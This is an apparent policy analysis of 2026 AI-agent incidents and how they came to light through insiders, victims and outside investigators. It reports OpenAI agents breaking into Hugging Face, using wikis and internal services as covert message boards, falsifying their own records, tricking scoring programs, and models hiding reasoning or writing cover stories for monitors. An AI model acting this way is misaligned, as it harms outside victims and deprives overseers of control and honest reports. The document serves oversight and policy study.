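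An employee who thought the leaders were wrong could have called the RCMP that week, but there is no public sign that anyone did. The people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal did so after the deaths, too late to help the victims. Legal protection might have persuaded one of them to call in June. It would also have let a single reviewer overrule the company and send a user's private conversations to the police, the harm a high threshold is meant to prevent. A legislator who wanted such calls would have to decide how sure the reviewer must be, and would face the same problem of false alarms as OpenAI.

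## AI agents that entered outside systems, 2026

Over the weekend of 11 July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. An agent is an AI system that carries out a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Apparently nobody at OpenAI knew about the break-in as it happened, so no employee could have warned Hugging Face, which found the attack on its own.

Similar incidents became public over the next three months. Outside researchers, owners of affected websites and the developers disclosed most of the information, so these incidents are the strongest challenge so far to the claim that employees are the main source of safety-relevant facts.

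### How the attack on Hugging Face became known

Hugging Face gave the first public account in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company had detected the intrusion earlier that week and reported it to law enforcement. It could tell that AI agents had run the attack from start to finish, but not which model powered them or who operated them.

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes how the company found out that it was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, and staff at first saw no connection with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them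 while responding to the attack, and its investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. This exchange was Willison's favourite detail (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026), because OpenAI learned that it was responsible by trying to warn the victim.

OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, one day after discovering it and ten days after the break-in began. In a letter, state attorneys general (2026) stressed that OpenAI had identified its own products only after Hugging Face detected the intrusion and told the FBI. OpenAI might have reached the same conclusion without that help, since its own monitoring produced the 19 July alert, but the attack had ended six days before that alert.

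### What OpenAI's staff had noticed earlier

Some employees had seen related behaviour for weeks. According to OpenAI, agents in training began in May to leave notes for one another in an internal service meant for installing software. Around 26 May an internal team noticed this "message board", along with internet access that the agents were not supposed to have.

On 27 June responders followed up a security alert and found agents using the service as a message board during a hacking test. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders took the service offline after discovering that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July and led to the attack on Hugging Face.

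OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board at the time. People inside the company had the information but may not have seen why a regulator would care about it. Kwon and Casper list that understanding among the conditions for whistleblowing to work. The people who responded on 27 June evidently thought the test could safely continue.

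OpenAI first disclosed the message board on 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That was 71 days after the internal team saw it. The technical report followed three weeks later, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from it that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

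Insiders had probably already disclosed part of this history. The state attorneys general wrote on 4 August, the day before the conference talk, and quoted an account of an agent that had left notes on how agents could escape OpenAI's restrictions, and of tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected. The same passage cites four people familiar with OpenAI's training practices. These people seem to have told the public about the warning signs before OpenAI did, though not about the attack. OpenAI published a much fuller account within weeks, but by then the press and the attorneys general had started asking about earlier incidents.

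### METR's investigation

OpenAI also let outsiders examine what the agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI risk, spent six days at the company over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

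The outside evaluators had more access than such evaluators usually get. OpenAI gave them the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. But they could not run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data.

For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had assembled by looking for signs of the intrusion. They reported that this set was incomplete, and on the third visit they received 1,196 transcripts, found by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To check the new set, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Without the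 third visit, their account would have depended on a much smaller selection made by the company under investigation.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the three investigators could not read them in six days. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. The investigators also could not rule out that the model had lied about what other agents had done.

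They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. While the attack was spreading, 533 agents were active on the board, and over 90% of them quickly took part. The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task.

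On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its models were "hyperfocused" on solving a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions. The announcement did not mention that the agents had cooperated, how many there were, or that some had tried to falsify their own records. Wijk and colleagues found clear interest in such falsification in at least 20% of the agents they studied, and small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts.

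The investigators also corrected the earlier account of the agents' motive. Many agents had impossible tasks and were trying to trick the program that scored them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked, and stealing the answers seems to have mattered less. A company can lock answers away, but agents that work together to deceive an automated check are a bigger problem, because developers rely on such checks to monitor their models. However, the investigators found no case in which an agent's stated aim was to deceive people.

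The gaps in OpenAI's first account do not prove that it was hiding anything. It had known of its role for a day and called its findings preliminary, and OpenAI itself disclosed the message board before METR published. However, it took outsiders to establish how many agents had joined in and why.

METR's investigation could not show what OpenAI's staff and managers had known. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards in training since May and the agents' later activity against OpenAI's own systems. The seven agreed questions covered the models, the test and the agents' behaviour, but not the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or internal investigation. METR could therefore report when agents found the message board, but not why staff let the test of 27 June continue.

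OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing services for free. They admit that they didn't want to discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but readers cannot tell what those judgement calls were. In October OpenAI dismissed METR's contact at the company.

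Senator Blumenthal (2026) told Altman on 9 September that he was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of these failures. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on LessWrong blamed OpenAI for the investigation's terms and gave it no credit for openness. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that American air-crash investigators have, required by law if companies refuse. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

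### The German wiki

The Hugging Face attack prompted Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and three other researchers to look for unauthorised agents elsewhere on the internet. In late August they found them on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone could edit. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by agents.

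In *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, Willison (2026) gives dates from a report on the incident. Agents began posting on DseWiki on 24 May, and a human moderator noticed and cleaned up the posts on 2 June. In the week from 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits, many of which shared answers to timed tasks. As the moderator deleted pages, the agents made backup copies.

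Victims can report an incident without knowing which company is responsible. The moderator of a small website saw the damage three months before anyone publicly connected it with OpenAI, and presumably took it for spam. Hugging Face had a security team and still could not name its attacker on 16 July.

The researchers had good evidence that the agents were OpenAI's. About half the agents used names suggesting a link with the company, much of the traffic came from a Microsoft cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees repeatedly visited the site afterwards. Seetharaman and Satter published the story for Reuters on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wikis as message boards and that more transparency was needed, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges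 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

Insiders provided information that the researchers could not find on the wiki. Two people told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks and kept it quiet while executives dealt with Hugging Face. Four people said that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to examine a broader pattern of agent activity but had met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI's spokesperson denied that the legal team had discouraged investigation "of the incident" and said the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face.

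Willison found this denial specific and quite narrow, since it covers the lawyers but not the other people who allegedly resisted. He also doubted that a cover-up would make sense, because the evidence was on public websites. His objection is fair, but the evidence had been there since May and nobody had publicly traced it to OpenAI. The company may have thought that nobody would, or it may have been too busy in July and August to write about a lesser incident.

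OpenAI's earlier updates make its silence about the wiki harder to excuse. On 28 July, the company said it had found no other activity "at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face attack. This may have been accurate, since writing on an open wiki is much less serious than breaking into a company. But the statement gave readers little reason to suspect thousands of unauthorised edits to someone else's website. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, criticised the company for failing to disclose the episode.

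Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers began finding more sites within hours of the researchers' report. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) counted more than ten, drawing on six independent investigations. Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, told Reuters that OpenAI had not contacted him. On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and sent its servers millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026), in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, points out that the foundation discovered this activity and OpenAI did not report it.

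### Incidents at other developers and on government sites

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The announcement came nine days after OpenAI's, which may have prompted Anthropic to search its records. Meta made a disclosure in August.

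In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer, according to the Associated Press. The Australian government learned the same month of a June incident involving the online portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It had to be told, which suggests that even a national government may fail to notice or recognise an agent in its systems.

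The Wall Street Journal reported incidents from May involving Google's Gemini models, and Google then confirmed them in September. It is unclear where the newspaper got its information. An employee, an affected organisation or an official could have provided it, so the case is not evidence for or against the importance of insiders.

The table gives the dates for each incident. A dash marks a date that is not established.

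| Event | When it happened | When the company knew | When outsiders knew | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message board in OpenAI's training runs | From May | About 26 May (one team) | 5 August | OpenAI, after insiders had apparently described similar notes |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| DseWiki | 24 May to early July | Possibly 21 June; weeks before September, according to insiders | 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters |
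| More than ten other sites | Earlier in 2026 | – | September | Outside researchers |
| Wikimedia's services | – | – | 5 October | Wikimedia Foundation |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | – | September (government) | – |
| US government websites | Summer | – | September | OpenAI |
| Break-ins at three organisations | From April | – | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Meta's incident | – | – | August | Meta |
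| Gemini incidents | May | – | September | The Wall Street Journal, then Google |

### The delays and the legal deadlines

The time between when a company knew and when the public knew can be calculated for only three of these events. It was one day for OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face attack and 71 days for the message board in training.

It is unclear how long OpenAI knew about the agents' activity on DseWiki before the public did. According to tbreak, the researchers say activity on the wiki fell after visits from OpenAI's internet addresses on 21 June. If someone at OpenAI saw the agents' messages that day and shut the agents down, the public learned 75 days later. But the visits do not show who was looking or what they understood. If OpenAI's officials first heard of the activity in mid-August, the delay was about three weeks.

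For some of the other incidents, only the time since the event is known. The Australian government learned of the Medicare incident at least 63 days after it happened, counting from June 30 to September 1. For the Gemini incidents, the minimum is 93 days. The companies may not have known about the incidents for all of that time. OpenAI, for example, did not know about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

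A delay of 75 days is five times California's limit of 15 days for reporting a critical safety incident. New York will allow 72 hours from January 2027, and the European code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. But the wiki episode probably wouldn't have triggered any of these duties, because nobody was hurt and unwanted edits to an open website are hardly a serious breach.

California's clause on deception fits the wiki incident better than the Hugging Face incident. On the wiki, the agents shared ways to get around OpenAI's restrictions and mask their behaviour, apparently while doing ordinary web research. But OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that swapping answers on a wiki did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe.

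The European five-day deadline is the most likely to cover the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents involved used an internal research model, which the AI Act may exempt as pre-release research. The other 5% or so used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, although OpenAI was running it with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's public statement came well within the deadline if the five days are counted from 20 July. Anthropic's three break-ins might also count as serious breaches. Whether the Medicare and Gemini incidents count would depend on how much harm or disruption they caused.

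Such notices are mostly confidential, so even with a prompt notice, the public could have learned of an incident only months later, from a newspaper.

The deadlines also leave open who inside a company has to know of an incident before they start to run. The responders who looked at the message board on 27 June understood some of what was happening before their leaders did. Under New York's rule, a company could not wait for its executives to understand it too. But the rule would not have helped on 27 June, because agents misusing OpenAI's own software without injuring anyone would probably not have been a reportable incident.

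### Incidents without an outside victim

No incident in the table is known to have first become public through an employee, with the possible exception of the message board. But insiders told Reuters that OpenAI's officials had known about the wiki and that colleagues had resisted a wider investigation, which no victim or outside researcher could have found out.

But the table is biased towards incidents that left traces outside. When agents took control of OpenAI's internal software service in late June, no victim could report it and researchers had no public website to search. OpenAI told the software's supplier about the vulnerability on 6 July. The public learned the rest because the attack on Hugging Face made OpenAI reconstruct the preceding weeks. If the agents had stayed inside the company's network that month, the earlier incidents might still be unknown.

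Some developers disclose failures that harm nobody outside the company. METR had already documented 44 incidents, according to The Decoder, including agents that broke out of test environments or faked results. Nobody can say what fraction of all such incidents these 44 represent, because only the companies could count the rest.

Incidents without a victim may be the most useful to learn about, because they can precede harmful ones. An internal team saw the message board 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face began, and 14 days before it, the on-call staff decided to let the test continue. An auditor with access to the incident logs could have found both events, but a yearly audit would probably have come too late. An embedded evaluator might have heard about the alert in time and asked why the test was still running.

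An employee could also have raised the alarm, and legal protection might have made that more likely, but she would have had to see danger in something her company's responders considered tolerable. Protection could not have exposed the attack itself sooner, since no employee seems to have known about it until a week after it ended.

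## Resignations and anonymous accounts of unreleased models, autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 with a post on X accusing Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". By the next day the post had more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first stage of a training run.

Others soon explained why they had left. On 11 September Joe Benton, formerly of Anthropic's safety team, published *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). A day later Josh Engels explained why he had left Google DeepMind's safety team, in a post quoted in *‘We need more time’* (The Indian Express, 2026). Both men chose to join METR, whose researchers had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports,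 published an essay about his resignation in The Atlantic on 3 October. On 24 November Axios published *Scoop — AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), which reported what more than two dozen sources had said about unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic.

None of these people seems to have released a document. The table separates what they said that others could check from opinions and forecasts.

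| Speaker | Facts others could check | Opinions, their own or colleagues' | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety; models recognise tests | People building AI believe it could kill everyone, and admit more fear in private | Things "could be out of control" by the end of 2027 |
| Benton | The public learned of the Hugging Face attack only because the agents reached the open internet | Many former colleagues are terrified; companies underinvest in safety | AI could permanently disempower humanity within a few years |
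| Engels | None reported | AI development should slow down | A "terrifying chance" of immense harm within five years |
| Robinson | He knew of no colleague with experience in aviation or nuclear safety | OpenAI's culture is too optimistic for the risks | Releasing first and fixing later will keep causing failures |
| Sources in Mills | Some unreleased models hide or misstate their reasoning; staff dispute whether to train more | Many employees think the models cannot be safely released | Models smarter than people will be able to trick them |

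### The few new facts

Gizmodo noted that Coxon acknowledged he was revealing no secrets about what the industry's leaders believe. His most informative statements were favourable to Anthropic. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes him calling it "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI.

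That seems inconsistent with his post, which said that neither company was acting responsibly. He explained the difference in a Wall Street Journal interview carried by To Vima, saying he thinks no company can responsibly develop AI that outperforms people across many tasks unless governments intervene or the industry slows down together. He was objecting to the whole effort and had no specific wrongdoing at Anthropic to report. He had also worked there for only four months, and someone who trains models may see little of how managers decide to release them.

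Coxon told Axios that models' awareness of being tested was "just a daily fact" of working with them. This is a serious problem because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than it would elsewhere. But Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 had described such awareness a year earlier.

In a post quoted by The Tribune's *Another AI Researcher quits, claims companies racing to build machines* (2026), Benton said that the public had found out about the Hugging Face incident only because the agents "broke out onto the public internet". The sequence of events mostly supports him. OpenAI might have traced the attack to itself without Hugging Face's help, but nobody can say whether it would then have told the public.

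Anthropic offers a partial counterexample. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) reports that on 9 September the company disclosed a fourth case in which one of its models had broken into someone else's system, and said it had expanded its review to about 481 million transcripts. A company can therefore search its own records and publish what it finds. But the incident had happened eight months earlier, in January, and it too had an outside victim. The example doesn't address Benton's larger worry, that a company could lose control of a system internally without the public ever knowing.

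The most useful new fact came from Robinson, who had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. In passages that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter, thezvi, Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague there with experience of making aeroplanes fly safely or running nuclear reactors without a meltdown. A reader would not learn this from a system card, but an auditor could check it quickly from personnel files.

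The core of Robinson's critique was that OpenAI's field had not adopted enough professional safety engineering from other industries. Joshua Achiam, who still worked at OpenAI, publicly called this "substantial and correct." OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. He added, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, that it was strengthening security and working more with outside evaluators, but his reply did not address whom OpenAI hires.

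### What employees believe

Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sound measured in the press express fear privately. Outsiders usually cannot check such a report, but this time two current Anthropic employees responded under their own names, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

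Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), said Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Their statements support Coxon slightly less than they seem to, because Hubinger's estimate covers the ten years to 2036, while Coxon described fears about the next three or four.

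The estimate was not new either. Nolan points out that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. Hubinger's other admission was more informative. He wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was "not clearly on track to". An auditor could test this by asking to see the plan. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stressed that the admission came from the person responsible for the work.

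Critics suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would favour the largest firms. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports this suspicion and acknowledges that the warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise". Coxon's finances are some evidence against it in his case, because he left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there would have vested and still owned equity in OpenAI, which he was criticising just as harshly. Hubinger was probably not trying to raise his employer's valuation either, since he said publicly that it had no plan for its central safety problem.

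### Forecasts

Employees know more than outsiders about what the next model can do. They have less of an advantage in predicting whether AI will escape human control by 2028, because that also depends on models nobody has built yet, what governments do and whether the companies slow down. If the public sees each model six months after employees do, employees have a six-month head start on a forecast that covers years.

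Engels said he did not know the exact probability of immense harm, only that it was high enough to make this the most important problem in the world. Benton made his forecast conditional on progress continuing at its current pace and the industry not giving safety a higher priority. Coxon told The Wall Street Journal that the industry was on track for many of "the most aggressive" scenarios, a claim that can be checked at the end of 2027.

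Forecasts also get attributed to the wrong people. The Indian Express attributed the figure of more than 10% to Coxon, though it was Hubinger's. To judge how much to trust the figure, a reader needs to know whether it came from someone who has studied alignment for almost a decade, as Benton says Hubinger has, or from a researcher who trains models.

### Models that hide their reasoning

The Axios report contained the most specific claims about models. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and developers monitor this text for signs of cheating or other misbehaviour. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely or write a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Staff can notice when a model has written very little, but a cover story is harder to detect because a plausible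 false explanation looks much like an honest one.

Both behaviours can arise from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, earning rewards for passing tests. If a model passes a programming test by tampering with the program that scores it, the reward makes tampering more likely next time. If the developer then penalises the model for writing down plans to tamper, the model can avoid the penalty by tampering without writing down the plan. OpenAI researchers published an experiment with roughly this result in March 2025.

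The companies had also described the problem in their safety reports. Anthropic's February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that the model often used a hint in a question without mentioning it in its reasoning. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra acknowledged reduced monitorability, meaning that the written reasoning is a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests and shown more deception, according to Voice of Sikkim.

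The kind of behaviour Mills's sources described was therefore already known. If the sources are right, it persists, perhaps in a worse form, in models that outsiders cannot examine. But the report names no model or test and gives no rate. METR and Redwood Research had been far more precise about the agents that attacked Hugging Face, most of which also ran on an internal model.

The companies were open about having stronger models than the public could use. According to Nolan, OpenAI told reporters in September that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. Both companies had also publicised mathematical results from unreleased models.

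The disputes among staff were newer. Mills's sources described debates about whether to keep future frontier models in-house permanently, and whether to train new ones at all. Some insiders thought the control problems were fixable, and others wanted training to stop entirely. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had already called for the industry to slow down together, but a chief executive can support that while some of his own researchers want their company to stop now.

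In the replies that Mills printed, neither company denied the account. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow for more security. Outsiders could check that delay if Anthropic published the dates.

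### What staff can add to a published result

Readers of a system card cannot tell whether the staff who produced the results think it is a fair account. Robinson, who was the lead writer of the Astra card according to Mowshowitz, could have told them. He does not appear to have accused OpenAI of publishing false results, which is mildly reassuring about the card. Mowshowitz found its contents alarming enough to help explain why Robinson left. If Mowshowitz is right, the public already had the important facts, and Robinson's resignation was evidence that he thought OpenAI gave them little weight.

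Robinson wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and that its approach to safety begins with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. Several employees told Mills that executives were out of touch with the severity of the risks. OpenAI did cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after bad test results, which is evidence against these criticisms. But Robinson's complaint was broader than any one release, and a company can cancel its worst model while still rushing the others.

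He was particularly critical of "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, finding problems in use and then improving the safeguards. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon defended it as a "massive success", and argued that if further scaling has become too dangerous, the company learned this through iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee and lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, replied that some flaws come to light only when people use a product, but that releasing a model with flaws the company already knows about may teach it nothing and only speed up the launch.

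To find out whether OpenAI does this, someone would have to list the flaws that staff knew about before each launch and compare them with what the company fixed and what it disclosed. An auditor with the internal test logs could do this for all 12 launches Robinson worked on. An employee could do it from memory for one or two, and might also know who had argued for waiting.

Outside evaluators can also describe unreleased models. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read their chains of thought and review non-public evidence about the risk of agents causing harm inside the companies. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* calls this the first systematic study of what newly trained models could get away with at the companies that built them. METR wrote a private report for each company, which could then approve the non-public evidence that METR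 published. Mills's sources did not need such approval but could not offer systematic tests like METR's.

### Who speaks, and what they leave behind

Public resignations are a poor guide to how many employees are worried. At a company with 1,000 researchers, outsiders would read five warnings whether 100 researchers thought the company reckless and 5% of them resigned publicly, or 500 thought so and 1% of them did. Employees who trust their company also rarely write publicly about why they stay.

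In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking only for tools that could deliberately slow automated AI development. The letter is a better measure of how widespread the concern was because most signatories presumably kept their jobs, which avoids the bias towards people who leave. But Amodei signed it too, according to To Vima, so a signature doesn't show whether someone distrusted management. An auditor could use an anonymous survey to ask all the researchers more directly whether they believe their company's latest model is safe to release.

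The number of sources behind the Axios report is also less informative than it looks, because some of them worked outside the two companies and Mills does not say how many supported each claim. For example, two people might have read the misleading chains of thought while twenty others had only heard about them.

Employees have good reason to stay anonymous and to leave documents alone. The blog Astral Codex Ten warns that companies check how often each employee opened a leaked document, on the theory that someone agonising over whether to leak it will keep rereading it. It also warns that someone who complains internally and then goes public is easy to identify. The Right to Warn letter recommended that order for companies with an adequate anonymous process. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, citing their handling of sensitive information, which gave its remaining staff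 another reason to be careful.

Hubinger, Marks and Achiam openly criticised the state of safety at their companies while still employed there. In 2024, every current OpenAI employee who signed the Right to Warn letter did so anonymously. The contrast suggests that some opinions had become safer to voice, perhaps because the chief executives were saying similar things, but not that an employee could safely publish a confidential test result. The chance that someone speaks without legal protection (*w0* above) is probably very different for opinions and for confidential results.

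That chance also depends on who has already spoken. Benton had planned to write about his departure eventually, and said that Coxon's resignation made him want to say more that week. Mowshowitz calls Coxon the tipping point of a "preference cascade", in which people who privately share a view begin to express it once others do. Protection that persuades one employee to speak may therefore lead others to speak too, an effect the simple formula leaves out. The later statements are weaker as independent evidence, however, because each speaker had heard the earlier ones.

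Industry leaders were already moving toward a slowdown when Coxon resigned. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for a coordinated slowdown two days earlier. Four days after the resignation, Amodei called for a slower pace and promised to admit embedded evaluators. Coxon may have hastened Amodei's commitment, and certainly gave it a larger audience.

### What a confidential report would have told a regulator

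Benton complained that the frontier of AI is "invisible to everyone outside the companies". The case for protecting whistleblowers starts from the same problem, but he proposed other remedies: more disclosure about the pace of progress, stricter reporting of incidents and near-misses, minimum standards for safety frameworks, and independent assessments. He had an interest in recommending independent assessments because he was about to join an organisation that carries them out, but he had also seen from the inside what the existing rules miss.

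California's confidential summaries of risk from internal use come closest to covering what Mills's sources described. If a developer had assessed whether hidden reasoning made a model dangerous to use in-house, the summary should include that assessment, perhaps with the figures missing from the Axios report. The state could have received the summary before Axios published, or as late as about three months after the assessment. Because the summaries are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether California's officials already knew what Axios reported.

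The summary would probably not mention that many employees thought the model unsafe to release, or that some wanted to stop training, because a dispute among staff is not a risk assessment. Officials could ask about such disputes if they knew of them, and the Axios report gave them a reason to ask. An auditor who interviewed staff could find out how many held each view and why management disagreed.

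Investors might also have a claim to some of this information. Nolan notes that both companies would have to disclose risks in the prospectuses they file before selling shares to the public, and Anthropic has since gone public. If a company may never be able to sell its best model, that is a commercial problem as well as a safety problem. But lawyers write prospectuses to cover every possible risk, and a warning that a model might prove unsafe would not tell investors that the people testing it already think it is.

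If either company keeps its most capable models in-house, outsiders will lose much of the information they now receive. Such a model would not trigger the American release reports and might not trigger the European model reports. American officials would have only the confidential summaries and whatever the company let evaluators publish, and the public would depend much more on employees.

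## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, October 2026

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR while it investigated the Hugging Face attack.

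If OpenAI dismissed the three researchers for being too open with outsiders, its staff will probably tell the next evaluator less. If the researchers passed on trade secrets, many employers would have dismissed them too. The public evidence doesn't show which account is right.

### From a leak inquiry to the dismissals

The dispute began with a disagreement about how models should reason. Over the summer, people at several AI companies discussed new designs in which a model does more of its thinking internally and writes down fewer steps. Such a model may be more capable, but people monitoring its chain of thought can learn less from it.

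Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack for METR, drafted a proposal that companies avoid these designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel, and by August he and some colleagues had written a similar proposal.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but showed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation within weeks. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had used disappearing messages in their chats with an outside safety researcher on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

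Neither side has publicly contested that sequence of events. They disagree about whether any of the three mishandled sensitive information and about OpenAI's real reason for dismissing them. The three deny leaking anything to The Information. Balesni says OpenAI's investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, and Greenblatt also denies leaking anything to the publication.

### What each side says

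Korbak says OpenAI told him it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that nobody told him what he had said wrong and that he received nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

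Balesni says OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property, which he denies doing. He says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

Wang says the only reason OpenAI gave for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had granted her that access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. She says she then opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, but she did not say what it objected to.

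Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* calls the three explanations divergent. They don't necessarily conflict, because three people can break a policy on sensitive information in different ways, and an investigation into one leak may uncover something unrelated.

On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They wrote that they had acted within the company's working norms, and that staff had been developing procedures as they went during the Hugging Face investigation. They urged OpenAI to honour its promise to embed outside auditors, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and let its researchers talk freely with outside safety researchers. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations.

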